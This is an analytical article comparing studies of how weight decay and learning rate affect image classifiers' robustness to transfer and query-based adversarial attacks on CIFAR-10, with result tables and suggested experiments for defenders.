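Zimmer and Karame varied the target's settings instead. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, keeping the learning rate at 0.1, and attacked 1,000 test images with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attack combined ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings, including a weight decay of 0.0005. The query attack, Square, could make up to 500 queries per image.

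The experiments covered single networks and ensembles, which average their members' scores. The members of an ensemble trained either on the full data set or on separate parts of it. The table shows results for a single network and for five networks trained on disjoint random parts of the data.

| Weight decay | Single: clean | Single: transfer | Single: queries | Five: clean | Five: transfer | Five: queries |
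|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% | 27% | 77% | 65% | 31% |
| 0.00001 | 88% | 18% | 25% | 78% | 65% | 30% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 1% | 32% | 78% | 67% | 34% |
| 0.0005 | 95% | 0% | 28% | 89% | 48% | 45% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% | 91% | 3% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% | 87% | 10% | 35% |

Averaged over ensemble sizes, robust accuracy against transfer attacks reached 65% for models trained on disjoint data, at a weight decay of 0.000002 and with a clean accuracy of 77%. It reached only about 27% for models trained on the full data. Against query attacks, the average for disjoint data ranged from 32% to 46% and generally rose with weight decay. The average for full data was nearly flat, at 36% to 42% up to a weight decay of 0.008.

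Much of the protection against transferred attacks comes from splitting the data. At the default weight decay, five networks trained on disjoint subsets of the data had a robust accuracy of 48%, while five trained on the full data had 0%.

The results are also noisy for single networks. Robust accuracy against transfer attacks was 27%, 41% and 18% at weight decays of 0.000002, 0.000004 and 0.000008. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the peak at 41% may be partly due to chance.

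Neither kind of robustness changes steadily with weight decay. Robust accuracy against transfer attacks is lowest near the default weight decay for single networks, and at 0.002 to 0.004 for the five networks. It rises slightly at 0.01. Robust accuracy against query attacks falls at 0.01, along with clean accuracy.

Lower clean accuracy can't explain the whole transfer gain. When weight decay rose from 0.0002 to 0.01, the five networks' clean accuracy stayed about the same (86% and 87%), but their robust accuracy fell from 64% to 10%.

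### The larger effect of the learning rate

The improvements that Zimmer and Karame emphasise come from changing the learning rate. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28. For a single network, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 0% to 48%, but lowered it against query attacks from 26% to 13% and reduced clean accuracy from 95% to 83%.

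The weight decay results may partly be a learning rate effect, since the effective learning rate in these networks depends on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. A single network with a learning rate of 0.001 and the default weight decay had 89% clean accuracy and 31% robust accuracy against transfer attacks. Networks with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.000004 or 0.000008 have nearly the same product. Their clean accuracies were 87% and 89%, and their robust accuracies were 41% and 18%, respectively. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate an effect of smaller weights.

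Zimmer and Karame also tested the learning rate on ImageNet, with similar but smaller effects. They report no weight decay results for ImageNet.

### Why the two attacks might respond differently

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which they expect weak regularisation to increase. The target's gradients then align poorly with those of a smooth surrogate, so attacks transfer less well. Query attacks work directly on the target, so this misalignment doesn't affect them.

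For query attacks they use a bound on the smallest successful perturbation. If the loss must rise by $c$ to change the label, the input gradient is $h$ and the largest curvature is σ, the perturbation must have an l2 size of at least

$$\frac{c}{\|h\|_2}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|h\|_2^3}.$$

With $c=1$ and a gradient of size 2, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the bound from 0.375 to 0.25. Greater curvature weakens the guarantee, although the perturbation actually needed might not change.

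The argument for transfer is less secure. The paper claims that an upper bound on the probability of transfer falls as the target's curvature rises, but the printed formula subtracts that curvature in a denominator, so raising it alone raises the bound. The bound can fall only if the gradients also become less similar.

Their measurements do show this for the learning rate. The median cosine between a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and its targets was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates, and approached zero for those trained at the lowest rates. They don't report the same measurement for weight decay.

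### Surrogates that copy the target's settings

All ten surrogates used default settings, so a target with unusual settings may have resisted their attacks simply because it differed from them. The appendix adds another architecture and the full results for momentum, batch size and weight decay, but neither it nor the main experiments include surrogates trained with the target's own settings.

Other evidence suggests that attacks work better when the surrogate is trained like the target. The larger surrogates that Gubri and colleagues trained worked best at the targets' own weight decay. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found a similar pattern with adversarial training on ImageNet, where adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate of attacks on adversarially trained targets by 6.5 percentage points on average. If weak weight decay protects a network in the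 same way, an attacker could recover at least some of the lost success by retraining the surrogates to match.

But matching the surrogate's regularisation to the target's might not help much. If weak regularisation makes each network learn different stray features, two weakly regularised networks could have poorly aligned gradients even with identical settings. In the linear example, the weakly regularised target was hardest to attack when the surrogate was also weakly regularised. Gubri and colleagues didn't vary the targets' weight decay, so their results don't show whether matching helps.

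An earlier study also leaves the question open. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) built ensembles whose members trained on disjoint data, each with its own tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Using regression, they attribute about 35 percentage points of robust accuracy against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 to this tuning. However, their baseline ensembles trained on the full data set, so the estimate combines the effects of tuning and splitting the data. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the estimated effect was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

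A defender can't count on keeping the weight decay secret. Demontis and colleagues cite published techniques for estimating a model's regularisation. An attacker could also train surrogate models at several regularisation strengths and average their gradients.

### Opposite advice to defenders

The two studies emphasise different parts of the same formula. Demontis and colleagues advise strong regularisation because it shrinks the target's gradients, while Zimmer and Karame favour weak regularisation against transfer because it lowers the target's alignment with the attacker's surrogates. Both observations may be correct, since stronger regularisation can shrink the gradients and increase the alignment at the same time.

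The models also differ. The digit and malware experiments used mostly linear or kernel classifiers on two-class problems, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments used deep networks on a ten-class problem. In those networks, weight decay also changes the effective learning rate.

To decide between the two recommendations, researchers could train targets at many weight decay settings and attack each one with surrogates trained at every setting, including the target's own. The surrogates should be trained on separate data and from several random starts, and some attacks should average over many surrogates. Each target should be judged by its robust accuracy against the best of these attacks.

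Weakly regularised targets will lose their advantage against matched surrogates if it comes only from surrogate mismatch, but will keep it if their gradients really are idiosyncratic. If strongly regularised targets do best against the strongest attack, the advice from the digit experiments also applies to deep networks. Repeating the comparison with the product of learning rate and weight decay held constant would show whether weight decay has an effect of its own. Measuring the cosine and the gradient size relative to the score would then help explain the result.

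### Defending against both kinds of attack

A model can have high robust accuracy against transfer attacks and still be highly vulnerable. At a weight decay of 0.000001, the five networks trained on disjoint data had a robust accuracy of 65% against the transfer attack but only 31% against an attack using 500 queries. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the networks' true robust accuracy at that budget is at most about 31%. The transfer attack, which relied on surrogates, failed to find many of the adversarial inputs within that budget.

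A defender who expects both attacks should therefore compare networks by the lower of their two figures. Among these five networks, that figure peaked at 45% with a weight decay of 0.0004 to 0.0005, which is close to the default. It was lower at both the smallest and largest weight decays.

Zimmer and Karame also searched 100 combinations of settings for each type of model, looking for high accuracy both on clean inputs and under whichever of the two attacks lowered it more. The weight decays they recommend range from 0.0000026 to 0.005, a factor of almost 2,000. The recommended learning rates and batch sizes vary too, so no single weight decay is best for every set-up. For a single network, the recommended combination gave 87% accuracy on clean inputs, 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks.

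Compared with that network, an adversarially trained one had robust accuracy 18 points higher against transfer attacks and 38 points higher against query attacks, while its clean accuracy was only 1 point lower. However, adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor, whereas tuning the ordinary settings reduced the average number of training epochs.

Djilani and colleagues likewise found that ImageNet models trained to withstand white-box attacks also resisted attackers without access to the model. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87% of the time against an ordinary model, but 2% against an adversarially trained model from 2020.
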